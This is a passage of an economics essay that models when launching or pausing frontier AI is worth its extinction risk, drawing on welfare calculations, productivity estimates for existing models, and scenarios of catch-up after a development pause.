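shortfall = (1 − e^(−0.5)) ÷ 0.05 + e^(−0.5) ÷ 0.04 = 7.87 + 15.16 = 23.03.

The path is worth 326.97, and the risk cutoff is 1 − 326.97 ÷ 341.67 = 4.3 per cent.

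For a ten-year delay, growth is 2 per cent during the wait and 10 per cent afterwards:

shortfall = (1 − e^(−0.4)) ÷ 0.04 + e^(−0.4) ÷ 0.12 = 8.24 + 5.59 = 13.83.

This path is worth 336.17 if the wait makes AI completely safe, which gives a cutoff of 1.6 per cent. The table also shows the cutoffs if fast AI halves mortality:

| Comparison path | Value | Cutoff | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
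|---|---|---|---|
| Static present | 300.0 | 12.2% | 34.5% |
| No AI, 2 per cent growth | 325.0 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Diffusion, 3 per cent for ten years, then 2 | 327.0 | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| Ten-year delay, then safe AI | 336.2 | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Ten-year delay with diffusion meanwhile | 337.1 | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Five-year delay, then safe AI | 338.6 | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The values in the second column are for AI that leaves mortality unchanged. In the last column, mortality halves as soon as fast AI arrives, and the fast path is worth 458.0. Mortality stays at 1 per cent on paths that never get this AI, and on delayed paths until it arrives. With a ten-year delay, the waiting years are worth 55.2 and all later years 376.2, for a total of 431.4, so the cutoff is 1 − 431.4 ÷ 458.0 = 5.8 per cent.

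Someone who puts the present risk at 3 per cent and expects AI to bring no reduction in mortality would launch it if the alternative were a world without AI, but would wait if ten years of work could make it safe.

The no-AI row also covers the strict frozen-capability path. Jones starts from today's consumption, which already includes what AI has added so far, and assumes it grows at the trend rate. In a world that lost its existing AI, consumption would start slightly lower. If it started 1 per cent lower, the cutoff would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points.

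### Why "later" matters more than diffusion

Without mortality gains, fast AI is worth 16.7 more than no AI. The diffusion path provides 2.0 of this gain, and the ten-year delay provides 11.2.

The spread of today's models adds so little because an extra percentage point of growth for ten years leaves consumption only about 10.5 per cent higher in the long run. The fast path gains the same lead over the no-AI path in fifteen months and then keeps extending it. If the same frontier is reached later, the world still gets all of that further growth after the delay.

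For a delay of D years that ends in safe AI, the cutoff without mortality gains is

4.9 per cent × (1 − e^(−0.04D)).

Each year of waiting shrinks the remaining gain from AI by about 4 per cent. Half of that comes from discounting and half from ordinary growth, because people who are already richer benefit less from extra consumption. If the alternative is a one-year delay followed by safe AI, the cutoff for acceptable risk is only 0.2 per cent. Safe AI after a delay is worth more than the diffusion path unless the delay lasts about 53 years or longer.

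The difference is larger still if AI halves mortality. Fast AI is then worth 133.0 more than no AI. A ten-year delay keeps 106.4 of that gain, while diffusion still provides only 2.0, because in this calculation it adds money but no years of life. The delay would have to last about 200 years to be worth as little as diffusion.

That may underestimate existing AI, which could help develop some new medicines. If today's models lowered yearly mortality from 1 to 0.95 per cent, a tenth of the assumed effect of fast AI, the cutoff against the diffusion path would fall from 28.6 to 26.7 per cent. This small medical gain would change the cutoff more than the whole income gain from diffusion does.

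Replacing "never" with "later" has an even larger effect in Bostrom's simplest model, where the cutoff against never launching superintelligence is 97 per cent. If the alternative is a ten-year wait that makes it safe, people who wait can expect an average of

40 × (1 − e^(−10/40)) + e^(−10/40) × 1,400 = 1,099 years,

so the cutoff is 1 − 1,099 ÷ 1,400, or about 21 per cent. With a five-year wait it is 11 per cent.

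### When waiting only halves the risk

A ten-year delay might reduce the risk from AI without eliminating it. If it halved the risk, the risk would fall by about 6.7 per cent a year, which is slower than the 10 per cent a year in one of the cases in Houlden's *The AI dilemma growth vs existential risk*. The paper also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research.

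If the risk of launching today is δ, the three options are worth

now = (1 − δ) × 341.7

later = 55.2 + (1 − δ/2) × 281.0

never = 325.0.

The 55.2 is the value of the ten waiting years, which are safe here because the danger comes only at launch. Waiting is better than launching now when the present risk is above about 2.7 per cent. Above about 8.0 per cent, even the halved risk is too high, and never launching is best.

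| Present risk | Now | Later, at half the risk | Never | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 334.8 | 333.4 | 325.0 | now, later, never |
| 4% | 328.0 | 330.6 | 325.0 | later, now, never |
| 5% | 324.6 | 329.1 | 325.0 | later, never, now |
| 10% | 307.5 | 322.1 | 325.0 | never, later, now |

A planner who compares only "now" with "never" would launch at a risk of 4 per cent and give up AI for good at 5 per cent. Waiting would be better in both cases.

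Converting the units into years of life shows how much these mistakes matter. One unit is worth a year of present consumption per person, and six units are worth a year of life. At 5 per cent, waiting beats launching immediately by 4.6 units, or about nine months of life per person. Never launching beats launching immediately by only 0.4 units, or less than a month of life, which is far too small a margin to rely on when the inputs are this rough.

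Comparing only launching now with launching later can also mislead, so a planner has to rank both against never launching. Suppose the present risk is 10 per cent and ten years of research do nothing to reduce it. Launching now is worth 307.5 and launching later 308.1, slightly more because everyone at least gets the ten years. Never launching is worth 325, which makes it the best of the three.

If AI also halves mortality, launching now is best up to a risk of 9.8 per cent, and waiting is best from there to about 57 per cent. Comparing only "now" with "never" puts the cutoff at 29 per cent, so launching now would wrongly appear best at risks between 9.8 and 29 per cent.

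### The chance to decide again

Economists know this problem from decisions about large investments. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) uses the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would do permanent damage, whereas a decision to postpone it can be reversed. The government therefore has to compare building today with building at each possible later date, rather than only check that the benefits exceed the costs.

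In one of McDonald and Siegel's examples, the interest rate is 2 per cent and the benefits fluctuate with no upward trend. A project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents for every dollar it costs, because the owner can wait and invest only if conditions improve. They find it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If investors could always get their money back, waiting would have no such value.

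Launching an AI that might cause extinction is about as irreversible as a decision can be. But the calculation above assumes that a planner who waits must launch after ten years, whatever researchers have learned. At a present risk of 10 per cent, that assumption makes waiting worse than never launching.

Suppose instead that the research shows by year ten whether the AI is safe. There is an even chance that the risk turns out to be zero and an even chance that it is still 10 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, as before, but the planner can now launch only in the good case. Waiting is then worth

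0.5 × 336.2 + 0.5 × 325.0 = 330.6,

more than never launching (325.0) and much more than launching now (307.5). A planner can therefore have good reason to wait even when launching at the average future risk would be a mistake.

The planner would also accept less risk after ten years of ordinary growth, because people would be 22 per cent richer and have less to gain from additional consumption. The highest risk at which the planner would launch AI rather than give it up for good would fall from 4.9 to 4.0 per cent.

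The option to wait is worth less if the chance to launch might disappear. McDonald and Siegel find that a risk of the project suddenly becoming worthless has the same effect as a higher interest rate, making it better to invest sooner. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause on AI could become a permanent ban. The people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer more delay, and when the agreed date came, their successors could find their own reasons to postpone the launch again.

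Suppose a ten-year pause has a one-in-four chance of never ending, and AI is safe if the pause does end. The delayed path is then worth 0.75 × 336.2 + 0.25 × 325.0 = 333.4, and the risk cutoff for launching now rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff doubles from 5.8 to 11.6 per cent. Fear of a permanent ban is therefore a much stronger argument for speed among people who expect AI to extend lives.

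### Other curves and larger gains from diffusion

All the cutoffs change with γ. These are the results without mortality gains, with a year of life still worth six years' consumption today:

| Comparison path | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static present | 44.2% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| No AI | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Diffusion | 34.2% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Ten-year delay, then safe AI | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
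| Five-year delay, then safe AI | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

For all three curves, the cutoff falls much more when the alternative is a ten-year delay than when it is diffusion, though the difference shrinks as γ rises. With a nearly logarithmic curve, a planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the alternative were no AI, but only about one in sixteen if it were safe AI ten years later. For that planner, changing the alternative from no AI to later AI affects the cutoff about as much as switching to γ = 2.

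The gain from diffusion is more uncertain, and a larger one makes a real difference. The commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* who expects more than 5 per cent growth from existing AI does not say how long it would last. With γ = 2, the cutoffs for different durations are:

| Growth from today's models | Cutoff | Cutoff if fast AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent for ten years | 4.3% | 28.6% |
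| 5 per cent for ten years | 3.3% | 27.9% |
| 5 per cent for twenty years | 2.5% | 27.3% |
| 5 per cent for ever | 1.7% | 26.7% |

If the spread of today's models could sustain 5 per cent growth for twenty years, the acceptable risk would be about half what it is against a world without AI. At the other extreme, if it raised GDP by 1.5 per cent over ten years, as Arnon projects, the acceptable risk would fall only from 4.9 to 4.8 per cent.

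With γ = 2, even permanent growth of 5 per cent is worth slightly less than getting safe AI after ten years, for which the cutoff is 1.6 per cent. But with γ = 3, people gain so little from very high consumption that just twenty years of 5 per cent growth is worth more than safe AI after ten years. The cutoff is 0.7 per cent for the growth and 0.8 per cent for the delay.

If fast AI halves mortality, however, no amount of consumption from today's models can make up for the missing years of life. Even if diffusion immediately gave everyone unlimited consumption, that path would be worth only 350, and the cutoff would still be 23.6 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent against the ten-year delay.

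### Lasting risks, catch-up and dangers during the wait

The growth rates in these calculations are invented. Nobody knows whether fast AI would bring 10 per cent growth, or how much existing models would add during a halt. The cutoffs are useful for comparing the paths, but they are not estimates of how much risk the world should take.

The calculations also assume that the whole risk comes at launch. Growiec and Prettner consider several ways extinction could come later, including a danger that grows with the economy. In one version, the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises it by the same amount every year. Without countermeasures, extinction becomes certain in the long run.

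A simpler case is a constant, permanent yearly risk. In the model with γ = 2 and no mortality gains, fast AI is better than no AI if it adds less than about 0.10 per cent a year. Compared with AI that is safe after ten years, the limit is about 0.03 per cent, so the choice of comparison still changes it by a factor of about three. A yearly risk of 0.10 per cent adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century, which is more than the one-time cutoff of 4.9 per cent. The planner accepts the higher total because people live many good years before most of the danger comes.

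The delayed paths leave out catch-up. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory reaches later milestones faster once it resumes work. If catch-up recovered half of a ten-year delay, the cutoff would fall from 1.6 per cent towards the 0.9 per cent for a five-year delay. But Gan notes that faster progress after a pause could add risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with speed. The AI at the end of the wait would then be less safe than the calculation assumes.

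Finally, the calculation assumes no risk of extinction during the waiting years. Suppose instead that other threats have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year, and that fast AI would remove them immediately. The ten-year delay is then worth 333.1 instead of 336.2, and the cutoff rises from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Existing AI may be one of these threats. In Gan's model, the risk from AI still in use adds up throughout a pause, and a pause does more harm if it begins when models are already more dangerous.

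## How much of the gain needs more capable models

On Jones's assumptions, the spread of today's models hardly changes the acceptable risk if it adds 1.5 per cent to GDP, but roughly halves that risk if it sustains 5 per cent growth for twenty years. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much people could gain from models that never improved. Nobody has observed this directly, because the models have kept improving as their use spread.

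### An estimate that holds capability fixed

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated what the American economy would gain over ten years from the models of that time. Its researchers sampled 100,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude and used Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours, and AI cut the time by about 80 per cent.

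To estimate the gain for the whole economy, the researchers first calculated the gain on each task as the natural logarithm of the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. They weighted this gain by the share of working time an occupation spends on the task and by the occupation's share of all wages. For example, programmers spend an estimated 23 per cent of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI cuts that time by 80 per cent, the gain on the task is ln 5 = 1.61, and the gain for programmers as a group is 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.37. If programmers earned 1 per cent of all wages, this task would add about 0.37 per cent to the economy's productivity. The researchers counted the gain as zero for tasks that never appeared in the conversations.

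The result is a rise in labour productivity of 1.8 per cent a year for ten years, about as much as it has grown each year since 2019 from all causes. Anthropic states this as a growth rate, but it is a single gain of about 20 per cent in output per hour, spread over the ten years that Anthropic assumes universal adoption would take. If adoption took twenty years, the same gain would come to 0.9 per cent a year. Once everyone used AI for all these tasks, growth would return to trend.

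The economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar method in 2024 to predict that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over a decade. Anthropic's equivalent estimate is about 1.1 per cent a year. Acemoglu used much smaller time savings, taken from experiments with early tools, and assumed that firms would find AI worth using for only about a quarter of the tasks it could affect. Models have since become far more capable, so his figure is little help in estimating the gains under a freeze that begins now.

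The time savings are the weakest part of Anthropic's estimate. Claude has only the conversation to go on, which doesn't include the hours people spend afterwards checking and correcting the result. In randomised trials, AI has usually saved less time (56, 40, 26 or 14 per cent), and in one trial people took longer with it, although some of these trials tested earlier models. If the typical saving were 40 per cent instead of 80, the same method would give only about 0.6 per cent a year.

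Anthropic also tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The rank correlation with the true times was 0.44, close to the 0.50 for developers who had much more information. This supports the estimates of how long work takes without AI, but it doesn't test the estimates of how much time AI saves. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity* reports that Anthropic later allowed for tasks the AI fails at, which lowered the gain to about 1 percentage point a year.

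Other omissions make the estimate too low. It covers only chatbot conversations and leaves out faster research and any gain from reorganising firms around AI. It is also based on 2025 models, and a freeze today would preserve better ones.

In the model behind the earlier cutoffs, growth of 1.8 points above trend for ten years would lower the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent. Growth of 1 point above trend would lower it to 4.3 per cent, and Arnon's much smaller gain would lower it to 4.8. The published estimates of how much existing models can raise income differ widely, but under all of them the acceptable risk stays well above the 1.6 per cent that applies when the alternative is safe AI after a ten-year delay.

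### What evidence on use can show

By late 2025, official statistics showed no sign of faster growth. American labour productivity had grown by 1.8 per cent a year since 2019, compared with an average of 2.1 per cent since 1947. Anthropic's estimate could still be right, because it concerns a future in which everyone uses AI, but it relies on gains that nobody had yet measured in the economy as a whole.

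Counting the firms that use AI can miss much of its spread, because existing users can also use it for more of their work. The Ramp index of businesses that pay for AI rose by only 0.4 points in August 2026. But Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. People who use Anthropic's coding agent now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some of this growth would have happened even if the models had not improved, as programmers learned what agents could do. Some of it happened because the agents got better, and we can't tell from these figures how much growth came from each.

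Evidence from inside Anthropic has the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The same employees also produced more as they adopted new tools, so better hiring cannot explain the whole change. But a new tool can bring both a better model and a better way of using it. Anthropic has also organised its work around AI more thoroughly than most firms, so its experience may show the eventual effects of diffusion but not how soon other firms will see them.

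The most detailed evidence on scientists comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which combined a survey of 637 British and American researchers with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Ideas and analysis had become easier to produce, so physical experiments and checking AI output now held up more of the work.

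These are the scientists' own estimates of time saved, not counts of discoveries. Still, the backlog helps show what to expect if frontier models stopped improving. If laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test, a model that produces better hypotheses may help by reducing wasted tests, but one that only produces more of them will lengthen the queue.

Scientists also use AI for a narrow range of work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists may not yet have learned to use existing models for the rest of their work, which would leave a lot of room for diffusion. Or existing models may not be good enough at the rest, in which case only better ones would help. Usage records would look the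 same in both cases, but researchers could test which explanation is right by giving scientists time and training with one fixed model and seeing whether they began to use it for more kinds of work.

### Research with today's models and with better ones

Anthropic's economists have tried to calculate both possibilities. For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), they analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and modelled how much more science the same budget could produce. One scenario has the capabilities of current models and widespread adoption. In the other, AI does all the parts of research that are not physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results as multiples of present output:

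| Field | Current capabilities, widely used | AI does all non-physical research |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 | 15 to 16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3 to 4 |

The second column of numbers is much lower for chemistry because researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. The model leaves out the quality of the hypotheses and some of the cost of equipment and materials, so the true multiples could be lower.

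Doubling research does not double income. In the model that Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, uses for research, the yearly addition to technology is A^φ times research effort, where A is the existing level of technology. When φ is below zero, each new idea makes the next one harder to find. A permanent doubling of effort then raises technology in the long run by a factor of

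2^(1 ÷ (1 − φ)).

With φ = −2, an illustrative value, this is 1.26. If technology would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, it is 13 per cent above its old path after ten years, 19 per cent after twenty and never more than 26 per cent. A fifteenfold increase would eventually raise technology by about 150 per cent. Even an increase that large, if it happens only once, raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

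Measured in logarithms, current capabilities provide about a quarter of the long-run gain from full automation in computing, and between a quarter and a third in chemistry. The rest needs more capable models. Unlike the percentages above, these shares do not depend on φ. In RAND's Tool World, existing and near-term tools help researchers by smaller amounts and the gain in GDP is only 3 per cent by 2045, so the contribution of today's AI to research could also be well below these figures.

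### The tasks that hold back the rest

In 2026 Jones argued in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that even very capable AI will probably have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, although he expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era. As Conversable Economist recounts, the computer on an academic's desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but the academic's productivity has not risen in proportion. Average income growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

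Jones explains this with weak links, the same idea as the O-ring theory. Suppose a share s of all inputs to production becomes free and unlimited while the others stay as they were. In the standard formula for combining tasks, which Jones also uses, output then rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

The parameter σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and free software would be useless without more of everything else. These are the gains for two other values:

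| Share of inputs that becomes free | Rise in output, σ = 0.2 | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 0.5% | 2% |
| 14% | 4% | 16% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |

In Jones's illustration, GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up about half of all inputs. The formula gives the same figure at σ = 0.2. The estimate is cautious because it ignores what the replaced workers might produce in other jobs.

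The 14 per cent row uses Korinek and colleagues' estimate of the share of tasks that AI could affect in mid-2026. Today's models are far from able to make all of that work free, and doing so would raise output by only 4 per cent at the lower value of σ. Extending free work from half the economy to nine-tenths would add much more output than the first half did. If weak links matter as much as Jones thinks, most of the potential gain lies in tasks that existing models cannot do. However, incomes on the fast path might not be far above those on the diffusion path for a decade or two, and the big difference would appear only when AI could do nearly everything.

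Weak links are also a reason to doubt Anthropic's 1.8 per cent. A home inspector can write reports faster with AI, but still has to drive to the house. Anthropic's method treats gains on different tasks as independent, with each task keeping its share of total costs. If a worker spends a fifth of the day on tasks that AI makes five times as fast, the method gives a 38 per cent rise in output (5^0.2 = 1.38). But if the job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the same work takes 0.84 of a day (0.8 + 0.04), and output rises by only 19 per cent. Real jobs probably lie somewhere in between.

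### Which bottlenecks a better model would remove

Some bottlenecks exist because the models are not good enough, and others would remain however good the models became. Only the first kind is a reason to prefer that models keep improving.

Medical trials are mostly of the second kind. AI can propose many new drug molecules, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that trials to test whether they work still take years and cost a great deal. A better model might choose molecules that fail less often, but it could not make a five-year survival trial finish in one year. Existing software could still shorten the wait somewhat, which would be a gain from diffusion. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using AI to search health records for suitable patients, because finding volunteers delays many trials.

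In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Others noted that productivity rose only decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread. Firms could still reorganise around AI if frontier models stopped improving, as factories did around electric motors. Reorganising might even be easier, because firms would not have to redesign their work again for each new model.

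Making AI output easier to check depends only partly on more capable models. At Anthropic, even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Some have built tools to track what the agents are doing, which doesn't require better models. But people check AI output because it is sometimes wrong, so a more reliable model would need less checking. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the economist Mihai Codreanu likewise says that discovery still depends on kinds of task at which AI may not yet be very good.

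Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so they need not spend months looking for errors in an argument that a model has produced. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* says that this removed a critical bottleneck, and argues that other sciences will need something similar before they speed up as much. Better models should therefore bring the quickest gains in fields like mathematics, where checking a result takes almost no effort.

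### What newer models have added

In 2026, AI disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry and solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel wanted a test that did not depend on a lucky idea, so he challenged AI companies with a calculation in particle theory that was out of reach because it required so much computation. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude completed it about a month later. It is hard to see how wider use of the models of 2024 could have produced these results.

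These proofs are strong evidence that more capable models can do valuable work that earlier ones could not. The evidence about economic growth is weaker, because a proof may take decades to affect what people can buy, if it ever does.

Software is closer to the rest of the economy. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The eightfold increase in code accompanied only a doubling in the pace of improvement, which is consistent with the weak-links argument.

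The doubling is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

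If METR is right, one of the clearest uses of today's best models is building better ones. A halt would end that use and free the models and engineers for other work. But METR's findings don't show whether the same models and engineers would speed up drug development or car manufacturing as much, because improving a model on a test with clear answers is unusually easy to measure and repeat.

### Getting more from the same model

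People can get more out of a model as they learn how to use it. The physicist Matthew Schwartz found that academic scientists often struggle to get useful work out of models that solve famous problems elsewhere. In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz 2026), he describes how he stopped giving Claude the problems he would give a graduate student and looked for ones that suited it better. This led to BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations, which he has since applied with Claude in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of the connections to these fields were correct but of little scientific interest, and specialists had to steer the work towards questions their fields cared about.

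Schwartz doesn't measure the gain, but the story shows how a scientist can get more from a model by learning what it is good at. That learning could continue for years after a freeze, but it would be slow because each field needs its own experts to steer the model.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model's capability. Radar Digital reports that in biology and medicine, AI worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3 per cent of sessions with Claude Science, a specialised research product, compared with 23.7 per cent in ordinary Claude. Part of this gap may be because people use the specialised product for different tasks. More autonomy also doesn't necessarily mean better science, so the threefold difference should not count as a threefold gain.

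Adding information to a fixed model does not always help. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten examples of software tasks with their true completion times, the rank correlation between its estimates and the real times fell from 0.44 to 0.39. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and real times rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48.

Fine-tuning and specialised training offer more. Codreanu and colleagues counted over 2,600 specialised scientific models, for tasks such as predicting protein structures or the weather. Scientists use them about as much as coding assistants, and mostly for different tasks from general models. Under the looser freeze, specialised models could keep improving, and gains from either specialised or general models would make the other kind more useful.

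When lower running costs pay for extra attempts, the gain can be large. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^k

after k attempts. That is 59 per cent for four attempts and 89 per cent for ten. A tenfold fall in costs could therefore turn an unreliable model into a fairly reliable one without any change to its weights. However, the user needs a cheap way to recognise the right answer. A mathematician with Lean has one, and so does a programmer with good tests, but a chemist who must synthesise ten compounds to find the one that works has saved very little. More attempts also do nothing for a problem that the model can never solve.

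A diffusion path should include all these improvements, but estimates based on how people used AI in 2025 leave most of them out. No one has measured how much they would add across the economy.

### Forecasts with slow and rapid progress

The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* offers another way to divide the gain. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to people, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). This is the survey's closest scenario to a frozen frontier, though the frontier still advances in it. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists surveyed gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, a moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

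The economists' median forecasts for growth in 2050 are 2 per cent with slow AI progress and 3.5 per cent with rapid progress. Morningstar gives 2.8 per cent for the moderate scenario. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 1.7 per cent in the long run, according to the summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If we treat that as growth without AI, rapid progress adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth and slow progress adds 0.3. Five-sixths of the gain from rapid progress would then depend on AI continuing to improve quickly.

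Anthropic's estimate implies a larger share for existing models. Its 20 per cent gain in productivity, spread over the years to 2050, is about 0.7 points a year, roughly two-fifths of the 1.8-point gain the economists expect. The AI experts in the survey expect growth of 5.3 per cent with rapid progress, which is a gain of 3.6 points, and existing models would contribute about a fifth of that.

In each of these comparisons of central estimates, more than half of the gain needs models better than today's, but the shares are rough. The official forecasts may already include some AI, and the economists are very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 per cent, and at the bottom of that range more capable models would add nothing. Economists who expected growth that low mentioned war, social collapse and large numbers of people leaving work.

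### Telling a level effect from a growth effect

The difference matters most after the first decade or so. In Jones's model of research, machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. The people who do the rest can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which raises long-run growth by

θ ÷ [(1 − σ)(1 − φ)].

Automation of this kind has gone on for a long time, so its past contribution is already part of trend growth. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to increase θ and keep it higher. With σ = 0.5 and φ = −2, raising θ from 1 to 2 per cent a year would add about 0.7 percentage points to growth. If machines took over every research task, growth might accelerate without limit for some values of φ.

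A fixed AI model can raise θ only until firms and laboratories have gradually handed over all the tasks it can do, unless people keep finding ways to make it do more. In this economic model, a lasting growth effect therefore needs either a frontier that keeps advancing or an endless supply of better ways to use the same AI.

While AI is still spreading, a level effect and a growth effect look the same. Better evidence would come from places that finish adopting AI first, such as software companies that keep the same model for several years after nearly all their staff use it. If their output per hour settles at a higher level and then grows at its old rate, AI has had a level effect. If it keeps growing faster than before, with the same model and no further rise in use, AI can have a growth effect even when the frontier stops advancing.

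## Whether a delay only postpones progress or changes its course

If most of the gain from AI needs better models than today's, the loss from a halt depends largely on when those models arrive afterwards. In the delayed-frontier path used so far, development resumes where it stopped, at its old speed, so a two-year halt makes every later model two years late. But chips and ideas could pile up during the halt and speed up progress afterwards. Progress could instead stay slow if the money, skills and permission that AI development needs don't fully return.

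### Three courses after a two-year halt

We can count progress in years of full-speed development, so the fast path reaches stage 10 after ten years. A halt keeps the frontier at stage 0 for two years. In a plain shift, development then resumes at normal speed. With catch-up, it resumes at one and a half times normal speed until it makes up the lost time. With a lasting slowdown, it resumes at half speed.

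| Year | Fast path | Catch-up | Plain shift | Lasting slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 22 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 10 |

If progress catches up, nothing is late from year six onwards. A lasting slowdown makes the delay keep growing, from six years at stage 4 to twelve years at stage 10.

We can use Jones's formula to compare three courses that growth might take after a two-year halt, again with γ = 2 and no change in mortality. Growth is 2 per cent during the halt. In the catch-up case, it then rises to 14 per cent for four years before settling at 10 per cent. In the plain shift it goes straight to 10 per cent, and in the lasting slowdown it reaches only 6 per cent. If AI is safe after the halt, the world loses 0.1 per cent of the value of the fast path with catch-up, 0.4 per cent with a plain shift and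 1.5 per cent with a lasting slowdown. A plain delay would have to last about nine years to cause as large a loss as the lasting slowdown. The loss from a two-year halt can therefore vary by a factor of ten or more, depending on how fast the economy grows afterwards.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the effect of a delay somewhere between full catch-up and postponing all progress by the length of the delay, without estimating where. (An overhang is a stock of unused chips or ideas that allows faster progress later.) Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each training run how to do the next, and they can't get that experience while they wait.

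### Chips that keep accumulating

In Gan's model of a single laboratory, computing power doubles every six months whether or not the laboratory uses it for research. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

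If the laboratory pauses for P years at the start, a milestone that it would have reached after t years arrives after

log₂(2^t + 2^P − 1) years.

For the end of the takeoff period, t is 1.5:

| Pause | Takeoff ends in month | Delay at the end | Time from restart to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 months |
| 12 months | 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 30.5 | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
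| 36 months | 39.6 | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

After a 12-month pause, the first new milestone arrives a year late, the halfway point about six months late and the last about five months late. The laboratory recovers only part of the lost time, but it passes through the most dangerous stages much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same assumptions to a 36-month pause between two countries and finds that the leading country gets through the whole takeoff in less than four months.

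Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a more extreme case. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, proposes that the United States and China halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while they keep building computing power. The stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that ten times as much computing power would make a runaway process of AI improving AI about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the process would take less than a day.

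The effect is smaller under Gan's rule, in which research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A hundredfold increase in computing power then makes research ten times as fast, so a year's progress takes about five weeks, which still leaves little time to react.

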